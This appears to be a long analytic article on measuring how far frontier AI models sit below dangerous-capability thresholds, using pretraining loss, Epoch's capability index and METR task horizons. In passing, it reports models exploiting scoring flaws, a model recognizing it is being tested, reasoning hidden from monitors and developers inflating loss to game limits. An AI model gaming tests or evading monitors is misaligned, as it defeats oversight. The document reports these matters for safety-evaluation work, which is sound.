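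How long that margin would last depends on how fast loss is falling, and it had recently begun to fall faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI's unreleased model was 17 to 28 months from Pachocki's window at the old rate, but two and a half to four months from it at the new rate.

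The sevenfold figure depends on how the trend is fitted. Other methods gave figures between four and ten, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a summary of METR's work by the Swedish news site Techkoll. Even the low end is striking because, under the scaling law, loss should fall by less each year as it approaches the floor if effective compute grows by the same factor every year. For loss to fall seven times as fast, the number of times effective compute doubles each year must have risen at least sevenfold.

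One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw points out that OpenAI had widely known trouble scaling up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements at once, and then scaled up in several quick steps using hardware it had accumulated in the meantime. gw calls this the null hypothesis and says METR should have included it, but does not claim it is certainly true.

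The explanation fits the early part of the curve well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that OpenAI's pretraining losses barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. A company that had improved its pretraining so little would have had plenty of easy gains left.

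Anthropic's losses, which Kaplan published on December 4, are also consistent with catching up. They fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. An unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.225, so the rate since April is about 0.043 a year, roughly double the earlier rate. OpenAI's rate changed much more. METR concluded that Anthropic's loss had probably also fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and that the difference may be partly because OpenAI's curve was so flat beforehand.

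A developer setting a growth allowance in loss would have to judge whether the fast rate will last. If OpenAI was catching up, the rate should slow as the stored improvements run out. If AI systems are speeding up research on pretraining, which Pachocki thinks could become important as soon as 2027, the rate may hold or increase. Less than a year of fast decline is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right, so a cautious developer would plan for the faster rate.

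### Comparing losses between companies

OpenAI's loss of 0.732 and Anthropic's 0.225 are not comparable, because each company used its own sample of text. A shared sample would solve only part of the problem. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict and lowers the average loss. If one model reads a passage as 20 tokens with an average loss of 0.9 and another reads it as 30 tokens with an average loss of 0.6, both have a total loss of 18 and predict the passage equally well. A fixed limit on loss per token would still stop the second model sooner. Several OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is not difficult, and they are right, because developers can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

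The same problem might affect OpenAI's own curve, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o, and some readers suspect that the published figures don't correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord raised the broader possibility that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but does not rule it out, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of text was small.

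### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's disclosure and called loss "an excellent research tool", but objected to basing a limit on it. His main objection is that loss does not reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. The evidence is a comparison of pretraining losses with scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives the figures that 机器之心 took from Kaplan's charts.

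| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5, which had much more pretraining, has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points below o3. A limit on loss anywhere between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. A margin measured in loss can therefore put models in the wrong order as well as misstate the distance between them, and no rescaling of loss can fix this.

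These comparisons all involve models from 2024 and early 2025, when developers had just begun to use reinforcement learning at scale, so the gap may have been unusually wide. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a broader estimate from open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equally good pretraining, as measured by perplexity, scores on the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier as a whole (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was much the same whether Ivanov calculated perplexity on code, web pages or other text. If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

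Kaplan next objects that developers could easily evade a limit based on pretraining loss. A company can make its loss look worse without weakening the finished product, either by changing how it ends pretraining or by training the model to do something other than predict the next token. Customers do not choose models by their loss, so a worse figure costs the company nothing. But to look worse on a broad capability index, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

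Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), researchers at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, gave a cruder example two days earlier in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A developer could presumably build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model gives zero probability to any token with a Z in it, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite. Auditors would catch that at once, but subtler versions exist, and it may sometimes be unclear whether a change counts as cheating. For example, a company might have good technical reasons for training its model to predict several tokens at a time. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives. That may be true of accidental distortion, but Kaplan's point about cost is hard to answer once a company has a reason to want a worse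 figure.

Kaplan also argues that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Flaws in some of the thousands of practice environments Anthropic uses have contributed to recent incidents of misbehavior. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, those with more pretraining behaved better, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognize that it was being tested. OpenAI stresses, and Kaplan concedes, that stronger pretraining also carries a risk, because it lets models do more reasoning without writing it down where monitors can read it.

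Kaplan instead proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding measurements of the finished model: its general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. This is closer to the original proposal than the argument suggests. Pachocki had asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki had also listed advances outside pretraining as one of four challenges for the idea. The other three were the difficulty of comparing companies, the lack of a connection to practical evaluations, and the unknown floor.

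### What follows for a margin in either unit

A margin in loss can include only the part of the growth allowance that comes from pretraining, because better elicitation, new tools and further reinforcement learning don't change pretraining loss. Between Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, such a margin would have stayed the same width while the models gained 10.5 points on Anthropic's index. A developer could correct for this by assuming, from Ivanov's estimate, that pretraining accounts for about half of all growth. But that estimate comes from a period without limits on loss, and a company approaching a limit would put more of its effort into the other sources of growth.

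Effective compute can include the missing gains, but only through compute-equivalent gain, which requires a test score. To state o3's reinforcement learning as a multiple, a developer would have to estimate how much more pretraining would have taken GPT-4o from 127 to 149. The nearest comparison is GPT-4.5, whose additional pretraining added only 10 points. The multiple for the full 22 points therefore lies well beyond the data in Kaplan's comparison, and any estimate of it would depend mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

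The unknown floor causes a similar problem even within pretraining. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. With an α of 0.15, that fall corresponds to about 6 times the effective compute if the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.3, and about 70 times if the floor is 0.6. Both floors are illustrative, and OpenAI's α may well be different. A company that reports a margin as a multiple should therefore also report the loss and the floor it assumed, so that others can redo the conversion.

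Gaming matters less for a margin than for a shared limit, as long as the margin is for the developer's own use. A company that wants to know how close its model is to a threshold has no reason to distort its own measurement. It gains a reason when it has to report the margin to a regulator such as the EU's AI Office, or when a narrow margin would delay a release, because inflating the loss would make the margin look wider.

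Larsen and colleagues also point out that if companies stop training better models but keep looking for better algorithms, they accumulate improvements that they have not yet used. Someone could steal those improvements, or the company could apply them all at once when the limit ended. This problem affects limits on effective compute as much as limits on loss. Larsen and colleagues still favor a limit on loss, because even a temporary delay gives people more time, but they would prefer one that also restricted the build-up. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a company waits between training runs. Suppose its model is 4x below a threshold in January, and by July its researchers have doubled the efficiency of its algorithms and it has twice as many chips. The model is still 4x below, but the company's next run of the same length will reach the threshold. Its growth allowance therefore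 has to start from the largest run the company could carry out in July, whatever it last trained.

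## Benchmark points and capability indices

A benchmark score rises with any improvement the test can detect, whether from pretraining, reinforcement learning or a better prompt. Evaluators observe it directly, and a margin of 20 points on a named test is easy to understand. But a percentage point represents a different amount of capability on every test, and that amount also changes near the top or bottom of the same test.

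### Why raw points don't transfer

The same improvement can produce very different point gains on two mathematics tests. In data Epoch AI published on its index, GPT-4.1 scored 38% on a mock version of the AIME, an American high-school contest, and GPT-5 scored 87% four months later. On FrontierMath, the same two models scored 6% and 25%. A developer that based its growth allowance on these results would get 49 points from the mock AIME and 19 from FrontierMath.

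A test may not distinguish between models that score near its floor. Llama 3-8B, Gemma 2 9B and the original GPT-4 each scored 1% on the mock contest, although Epoch's index puts GPT-4 more than 9 points above Llama 3-8B. Easier tests leave strong models little room to improve their scores. GPT-4 had already scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, which left later models only 8 points to gain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a benchmark can compare models only while they score somewhere in the middle, and that models improve too fast to stay there long. Epoch estimates that a typical benchmark saturates within one to three years.

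A benchmark's floor is more dangerous for a margin than its ceiling. Suppose a model scores 1% on a test of bioweapons knowledge and evaluators try a better prompt. The score stays at 1%, so they set the elicitation allowance at zero. But the prompt may have helped a good deal, just not enough for the model to answer the easiest question on the test.

### How item response theory joins benchmarks

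Item response theory began in educational testing, as a way to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch uses it to build the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models and benchmarks on one scale. The equation, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the equation predicts a score of 50%. The slope α determines how quickly the score changes as C moves away from D. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that approaches 0% at one end and 100% at the other without reaching either.

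To get from scores back to capability, solve for C:

C = D + (1/α) × ln(score / (1 − score)).

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a score of 27% gives ln(0.27/0.73), or about −1, so the model is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty. A score of 88% gives ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2, so that model is two units above it. The models are three units apart. This gap depends on the benchmark's slope but not on its difficulty, which cancels out in the subtraction.

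Tests can be placed on a common scale when some models have taken more than one of them. Suppose every slope is 1. Model X scores 27% on an old test and model Y scores 50%, so Y is one unit ahead of X. On a newer test Y scores 27% and model Z scores 50%, so Z is one unit ahead of Y. Z is therefore two units ahead of X, although X and Z have no test in common. Y's two scores also show that the newer test is one unit harder. Real scores are less consistent, so Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to fit the whole set of scores.

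Slopes differ a lot between benchmarks. Epoch gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty (145.4 on the index) but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A margin of 20 percentage points therefore means little by itself. For the invented developer whose model scores 60%, with danger at 80%, that margin equals 4.7 index points on a test with ARC-AGI's slope and 12.3 on one with WeirdML's.

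### The Epoch index in figures

The index covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. An earlier version used 1,123 results from 147 models on 39 benchmarks. The current index includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, which excludes models that have scored only near the floor or ceiling.

The equation does not determine the zero point or the size of the unit. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling all of these values and halving the slopes. Epoch sets the zero point and the unit by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so one index point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. As with temperatures in Celsius, ratios of scores are not meaningful, so GPT-5 is not 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

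The record in November 2026 was 174, set by Claude Fable 5.2 on its release on November 9, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. If the scale can be trusted over that distance, Fable 5.2 is further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, when Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard Epoch sets for its staff, not even the two in the title, which top the index.

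Epoch reports each score with a 90% credible interval, the range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. The exceptions are the two anchor models, whose scores Epoch fixes by definition, and every other interval describes a position relative to them. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced the method that now produces the intervals, to give better-justified uncertainty and direct comparisons between models. For example, Bogaart and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

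Epoch fits the index to all its data at once, so new models and new results can change old scores. When GPT-6 Astra first topped the index, Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave its score as 166 and Fable 5.1's as 164. By October 23 the scores were 169 and 166, according to *The Epoch Brief*, another issue of the newsletter (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). A developer that had set a threshold at 175 for GPT-6 Astra would have lost 3 points of margin without any change in the model. It would do better to tie the threshold to a test or a reference model and recalculate the threshold whenever Epoch refits the index.

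### Anthropic's and METR's indices

Anthropic adapted Epoch's code for internal use and added its own benchmarks to produce an index usually called AECI. *Epoch AI*, an outside summary of what Anthropic disclosed with Claude Mythos Preview, says the index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on the two indices are not directly comparable. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, from the same set of notes, explains that the method lets Anthropic estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks. This is useful when there isn't time to run hundreds of tests on every version of a model.

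The two indices differ on the distances between some models. On Anthropic's index, as Kaplan's charts showed, o3 is 22 points above GPT-4o. In Epoch's older data, GPT-4o was at 128 or 129, depending on the version, and o3 was at 144, a gap of about 15. Both indices put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, and they are within a point of each other on GPT-4.5. Some of the difference over o3 may come from Epoch's later refits or from how each company ran the model. But an allowance of 15 points on one index could easily be 22 on the other, and a regulator comparing margins from two companies would need to know which index each had used.

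METR also has an index, the MCI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe its modelling method in an appendix to METR's November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update uses METR's own evaluations of public models and is about abilities that could speed up AI research, so it is narrower than the ECI but closer to a threshold developers actually have. These abilities "are getting harder to measure", in the words of the full title, and good tests for them are running short.

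### What fixes the distance between two scores

An index looks like an interval scale, and Epoch describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis, whose general argument against a scale of AI capability also covers indices, objects that this equality comes from the assumed logistic curve. The benchmark results mainly determine the order of the models, so the distances between their scores depend mostly on the curve.

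The choice of curve affects how a gain from 50% to 73% compares with a gain from 95% to 99% on the same test. On the logistic curve, the second gain is 1.66 times the first. On a curve based on the normal distribution, also common in psychometrics, it is only 1.11 times the first. On the complementary log-log curve, which is asymmetric, it is about two thirds of the first. Data can rule out a curve that fits badly, but Lewis thinks that several fit AI benchmarks about equally well. If each benchmark may have a curve of its own shape, the scores determine only the order of capability levels.

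A further problem is that people design benchmarks around current models. A test that every model fails or every model passes is not useful, so new tests cluster just above the frontier. This can distort measured progress when tests have different slopes. Suppose one generation of models improves by 10 units and the next by only 5, while test designers move from a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 to a harder one with a slope of 0.2. The first generation goes from 27% to 50% on the old benchmark, and the second goes from 27% to 50% on the new one. Progress has halved, but it looks steady. If both generations had improved by 10 units, the second would have gone from 27% to 73%, and steady progress would have looked like acceleration.

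Item response theory can detect this, because it estimates a slope for each benchmark from models tested on both. But by the time a new test arrives, strong models are usually near the ceiling of the old one and weak models are near the floor of the new one. The slope estimate then depends heavily on the ends of the curve, where scores carry the least information and the three curves above differ most. This matters for any claim that progress has sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports one such claim, METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025.

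Epoch's several cross-checks only partly address these objections. Epoch AI plots each benchmark's fitted curve over the actual scores, so anyone can see where the fit is poor. To limit cherry-picking, Epoch adds its own test runs and independent leaderboards to the scores that companies report. Switching to the Bayesian method moved scores by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. At launch, 5 index points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, a measure from outside the index. When Ho and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, it reliably detected a twofold speedup within two to three months.

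The plots are the most useful of these because they bear directly on the shape of the curve. The Bayesian method keeps the logistic equation, so its agreement with the old scores is not evidence for that equation. Results on synthetic data are not evidence for it either, to the extent that the data follow the curve the method assumes. Epoch warns that even if the ECI is linear, other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points.

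Lewis concedes that changing the curve would alter the fine detail of the index but not its overall pattern, and this helps Epoch more than any of the checks. But a margin is fine detail, since the October and November records were only 5 points apart. A developer can limit the effect by using tests on which both its model and the threshold score between 20% and 80%. In that range, replacing the logistic curve with the normal one changes the relative size of steps by less than a tenth. An asymmetric curve would change them more, so it is worth recalculating the margin with one to check the result.

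### Fitting the allowances to the unit

Noise suits this unit best, because evaluators already have it in points and the index turns it into an interval. In Epoch's equation, random error in a score is largest at 50% and shrinks toward either end, but the curve flattens faster than the error shrinks. The resulting error in capability is

2s / (α√(p(1 − p))),

where p is the expected score and s is the benchmark's random error at 50%. At 95% this error is 2.3 times as large as at 50%, although the score itself looks steadier. With an error of 5 percentage points at the middle of the curve, a test as steep as ARC-AGI locates a model to within about 1 index point and one as shallow as WeirdML to within 2.5.

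Combining many tests reduces the error, and the comparison between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 shows roughly how much remains. Astra was 3 points ahead in October. If a gap of that size means a 99% chance that Astra is truly ahead, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, assuming roughly normal errors. A noise allowance of about 2 points would then cover the error in the comparison with one-sided 95% confidence. That is small enough to be useful for judging a 5-point jump between successive records.

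Elicitation gains are also first measured in points, but their size depends heavily on the test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 22% on the mock AIME when it answered directly and 58% with a budget of 64,000 tokens for reasoning. Its FrontierMath score stayed at 3%, and its score on the index rose from 136.2 to 139.2. An evaluator who had forgotten to switch reasoning on would have needed an elicitation allowance of 36 points on the mock AIME, none on FrontierMath and 3 on the index. An allowance of 3 index points would have been badly misleading for a threshold that involved something like contest mathematics.

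The index has a clear advantage over raw points as models improve. The ECI has no maximum, so an allowance can cover several generations of models, whereas the developer with 20 points left on its test may find that the next model is near the ceiling. But an allowance that covers several generations relies on the curve over a longer distance. If the next model is as big a step as Fable 5.2 was, it will use up the whole margin on a test as steep as ARC-AGI but less than half of it on one as shallow as WeirdML.

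Enhancement is harder, because people who misuse a model usually want to improve it at one thing. Epoch warns that highly specialized models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own domain. For example, in its older data, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a very small programming model, scored 35% on GSM8K, about the same as Llama 2-13B, but was 21 points lower on the index.

A general index can hide a large gain in one skill. Suppose the index averages 40 equally informative tests with slopes of 0.1, and fine-tuning raises a model's score from 27% to 88% on one of them and changes nothing else. By a rough calculation, the model gains 30 index points on that test alone but only about 0.75 of a point on the general index. That gain is smaller than the noise, so a developer watching the general index would have no reason to investigate.

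The obvious remedy is to use indices for single domains, which Epoch has for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. They use the same scale as the general index, so a model with 160 in mathematics does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with 160 overall. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A margin in general index points would have wrongly placed GPT-6 Astra closer than Fable 5.1 to a software threshold.

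A domain index is based on less data than a general one. Epoch requires only two benchmarks with scores between 5% and 95%, and Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some cybersecurity scores rest on only a few tests. In September 2026, the nonprofit research institute Ai2 released *BenchMIRT*, a method that audits benchmarks question by question to find out which capabilities they measure. A developer could use a method like this to pick the questions closest to a dangerous skill and build an index from them.

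Even with a good domain index, someone has to decide which scores count as dangerous. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, 11 points behind the leaders. In an offline sandbox test by Epoch's researchers, it still built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. It did not manage the same with Chrome. A developer can use results like these, but not the index alone, to justify setting a threshold at 160 rather than 170.

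Anthropic's biology tests for Mythos 5.2 also lack a stated cutoff. Graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' submissions without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, though no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model is probably below the threshold but asks what higher number would have crossed it. Until Anthropic gives that number, nobody can calculate how much of the margin the increase used up.

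## Task-horizon length

A time horizon shows what a model can do more clearly than an index score of 160 does, because its unit is human working time. Suppose a developer thinks danger begins when a model can complete half of all 16-hour hacking tasks, and its present model completes half of all 2-hour ones. Under METR's method, the margin is three doublings (2 to 4, 4 to 8, and 8 to 16 hours) rather than 14 hours, and only the doublings could plausibly count as equal steps.

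### From timed attempts to a horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the result.

METR first pays professionals in those fields, with about five years' experience on average, to complete each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person 1 hour and another 4 hours counts as a 2-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it usually relies on an expert's estimate. A model then makes six independent attempts at every task, and reviewers look for attempts that passed by exploiting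 a flaw in the scoring. From the successes and failures METR fits a curve for that model:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and σ is the logistic function from Epoch's index. METR estimates h and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The equation is nearly the same as Epoch's, with the logarithm of the horizon as capability and the logarithm of task length as difficulty. But Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, whereas METR gets a task's difficulty by timing people on it.

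The formula depends only on the ratio of h to t, so the doubling is the natural unit. If β is 0.6, a model with a 2-hour horizon has a 65% chance on a 1-hour task, 35% on a 4-hour task and 14% on a 16-hour task. Raising its horizon from 2 hours to 4 adds 0.6 to its log-odds on every task, while raising a horizon from 14 hours to 16 adds only 0.12. A model three doublings below the threshold already completes one in seven of the 16-hour tasks that define it.

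A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and success on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A developer worried about one particular 16-hour attack would have to test that attack, since a model whose horizon is well below the threshold might carry it out reliably.

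### Faster doubling and wide intervals

Between 2019 and early 2025, the task horizons of the best models doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR released TH1.1, which enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 (METR, 2026). The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days on the new suite and 165 days on the old one. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thought the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, so a growth allowance measured in doublings depends somewhat on the choice of tasks.

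In a note on the measure's limitations, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026), one of its main authors, put the usual error from noise at about a factor of two, or one doubling, in each direction. Kwa could not tell whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Errors are somewhat smaller in comparisons between two models, because models tend to fail on the same tasks.

Intervals grow much wider when a model can do nearly everything in the suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is 2.5 doublings above the estimate, which would use up most of a three-doubling margin before the developer has allowed for anything else. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with this suite.

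Adding longer tasks to the test set reduces the uncertainty in a model's task horizon. When METR increased the number of tasks that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the horizon estimate to 2.3 times, or from 2.1 doublings above it to 1.2. However, METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 tasks and used estimated times for the rest.

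In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published an update that added tasks estimated to take people much longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. Models did worse on the update's more open-ended tasks, which call for judgment. They fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models are improving at evaluation design, with newer ones such as Opus 5.5 around the bar METR set and those of a year earlier clearly below it. But METR's Matt Putz expects trends on open-ended tasks to remain hard to establish.

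The gap matters most for the AI research threshold, because choosing what to study is part of research and no program can grade that choice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based horizons at 80% success with horizons from internal data at OpenAI and Google. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, a difference of more than five doublings in each case. Naam extrapolated the benchmark-based horizons from index scores, so the exact ratios are unreliable.

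If the gap were constant, with every horizon on real research work a thirtieth of the horizon on METR's tasks, the developer could divide its threshold by thirty too and the margin would still be three doublings. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark extrapolation implied. If that is right, a growth allowance taken from METR's tasks is too large for a threshold about research. It may be about right for a cyber threshold, since a program can often check whether an attack worked.

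Horizons also vary between fields. Kwa reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because the models had poor vision. A threshold of "16 hours" therefore means little unless the developer also names the kind of task.

### Where a doubling is easy

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley tested this on METR's public data, which covered 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, started from a version of the formula in which all models share one slope:

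log-odds of success = α − β log₂ t,

where α is the ability of the model. They then replaced log₂ t with f(log₂ t). The function f is a monotone spline, a smooth curve that can bend wherever the data require but can never turn downward. It converts human time into difficulty for AI, and it is the same for all 26 models. If METR's assumption held everywhere, f would be a straight line.

The relationship between how long a task takes people and how hard models find it is close to a straight line over most of the range. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, however, it is almost flat, meaning that longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, or 3.3 doublings.

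Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a fuller model that gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around f, and lets related tasks be unexpectedly hard or easy together. This model also accounts for how often repeated attempts at a task had the same result. If those attempts were independent, as METR's curve assumes, about 60% of the sets of attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Six attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of six tasks, so a developer that wants a smaller noise allowance should add more tasks before adding more attempts per task.

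To check the new curves, the researchers fitted them to four fifths of the task families (groups of similar tasks), predicted results on the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth. Both curves predicted better than the straight-line version on all twelve measures. The improvement came largely from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and the new estimates for some of them fall outside METR's published 95% intervals. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest models.

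In an example with invented numbers, each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6 on long tasks but by only 0.2 in the flat region, and a new tool raises the log-odds by 0.6 on every task. The tool lengthens a 2-hour horizon to 4 hours, which is one doubling, and a 3-minute horizon to 24 minutes, which is three. An evaluator who tested the tool on a small, cheap model with the 3-minute horizon and applied the result to a large model with the 2-hour horizon would set an enhancement allowance three times too big.

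That mistake is at least cautious. A flat stretch above the current model's horizon would be dangerous, because a modest improvement could then carry the model across several doublings at once. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight line to continue for tasks longer than the 30 hours now covered, and they draw a hypothetical curve with new flat and steep stretches. If a flat stretch lay just below a threshold of 100 hours, a margin of three doublings could be worth no more than one ordinary doubling. The developer would discover this only by testing models on tasks of that length.

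Their last result, however, partly supports METR's horizons. After rescaling, the abilities from their fuller model match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than that model's own horizons do. METR's straight line apparently gives some AI models the wrong horizon in minutes but spaces the models much as an ability scale would. So a developer that wants to add allowances may do better to use METR's horizons, or the abilities themselves, than more accurate horizons. It still needs the accurate horizons to state how long a task its model can do.

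### Choosing a success rate and a curve

METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which it predicts a model will succeed 80% of the time. Setting p to 80% in the formula shows that this horizon is 1.39/β doublings below the 50% horizon. If β is 0.6, this is 2.3 doublings, so a model with a 10-hour horizon at 50% has a 2-hour horizon at 80%.

The choice of success rate can affect a margin a great deal because METR fits a separate slope for each model. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose by 1.3 doublings but the 80% horizon rose by only about 0.5. An allowance of one doubling for growth would therefore have been too small at 50% and more than enough at 80%. If all models had the same slope, both horizons would rise by the same number of doublings, and the choice wouldn't affect the margin as long as the developer stated the threshold at the same success rate.

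The 80% horizon isn't a second independent measurement. Kwa points out that the curve has only two parameters, so better performance on very hard tasks can flatten it and lower the 80% horizon of a model that has improved. Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR ignores how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR's own checks mostly lengthened these horizons. A 99% horizon would suit a developer worried about reliable automation, but Kwa estimates that measuring it would require about 300 highly varied tasks in every range of length.

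METR (2026) reported those checks in a March note on modelling assumptions, for which it refitted the data with eleven alternative methods. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The table shows how far several changes moved the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6, which was 12 hours in the standard analysis, except for the row on capping, which gives the range for recent models.

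| Change to the analysis | New 50% horizon | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours | −0.4 |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 7 hours 11 minutes | −0.7 |
| Correct for random error in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes | −0.6 |
| Cap all task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower | About −0.2 |

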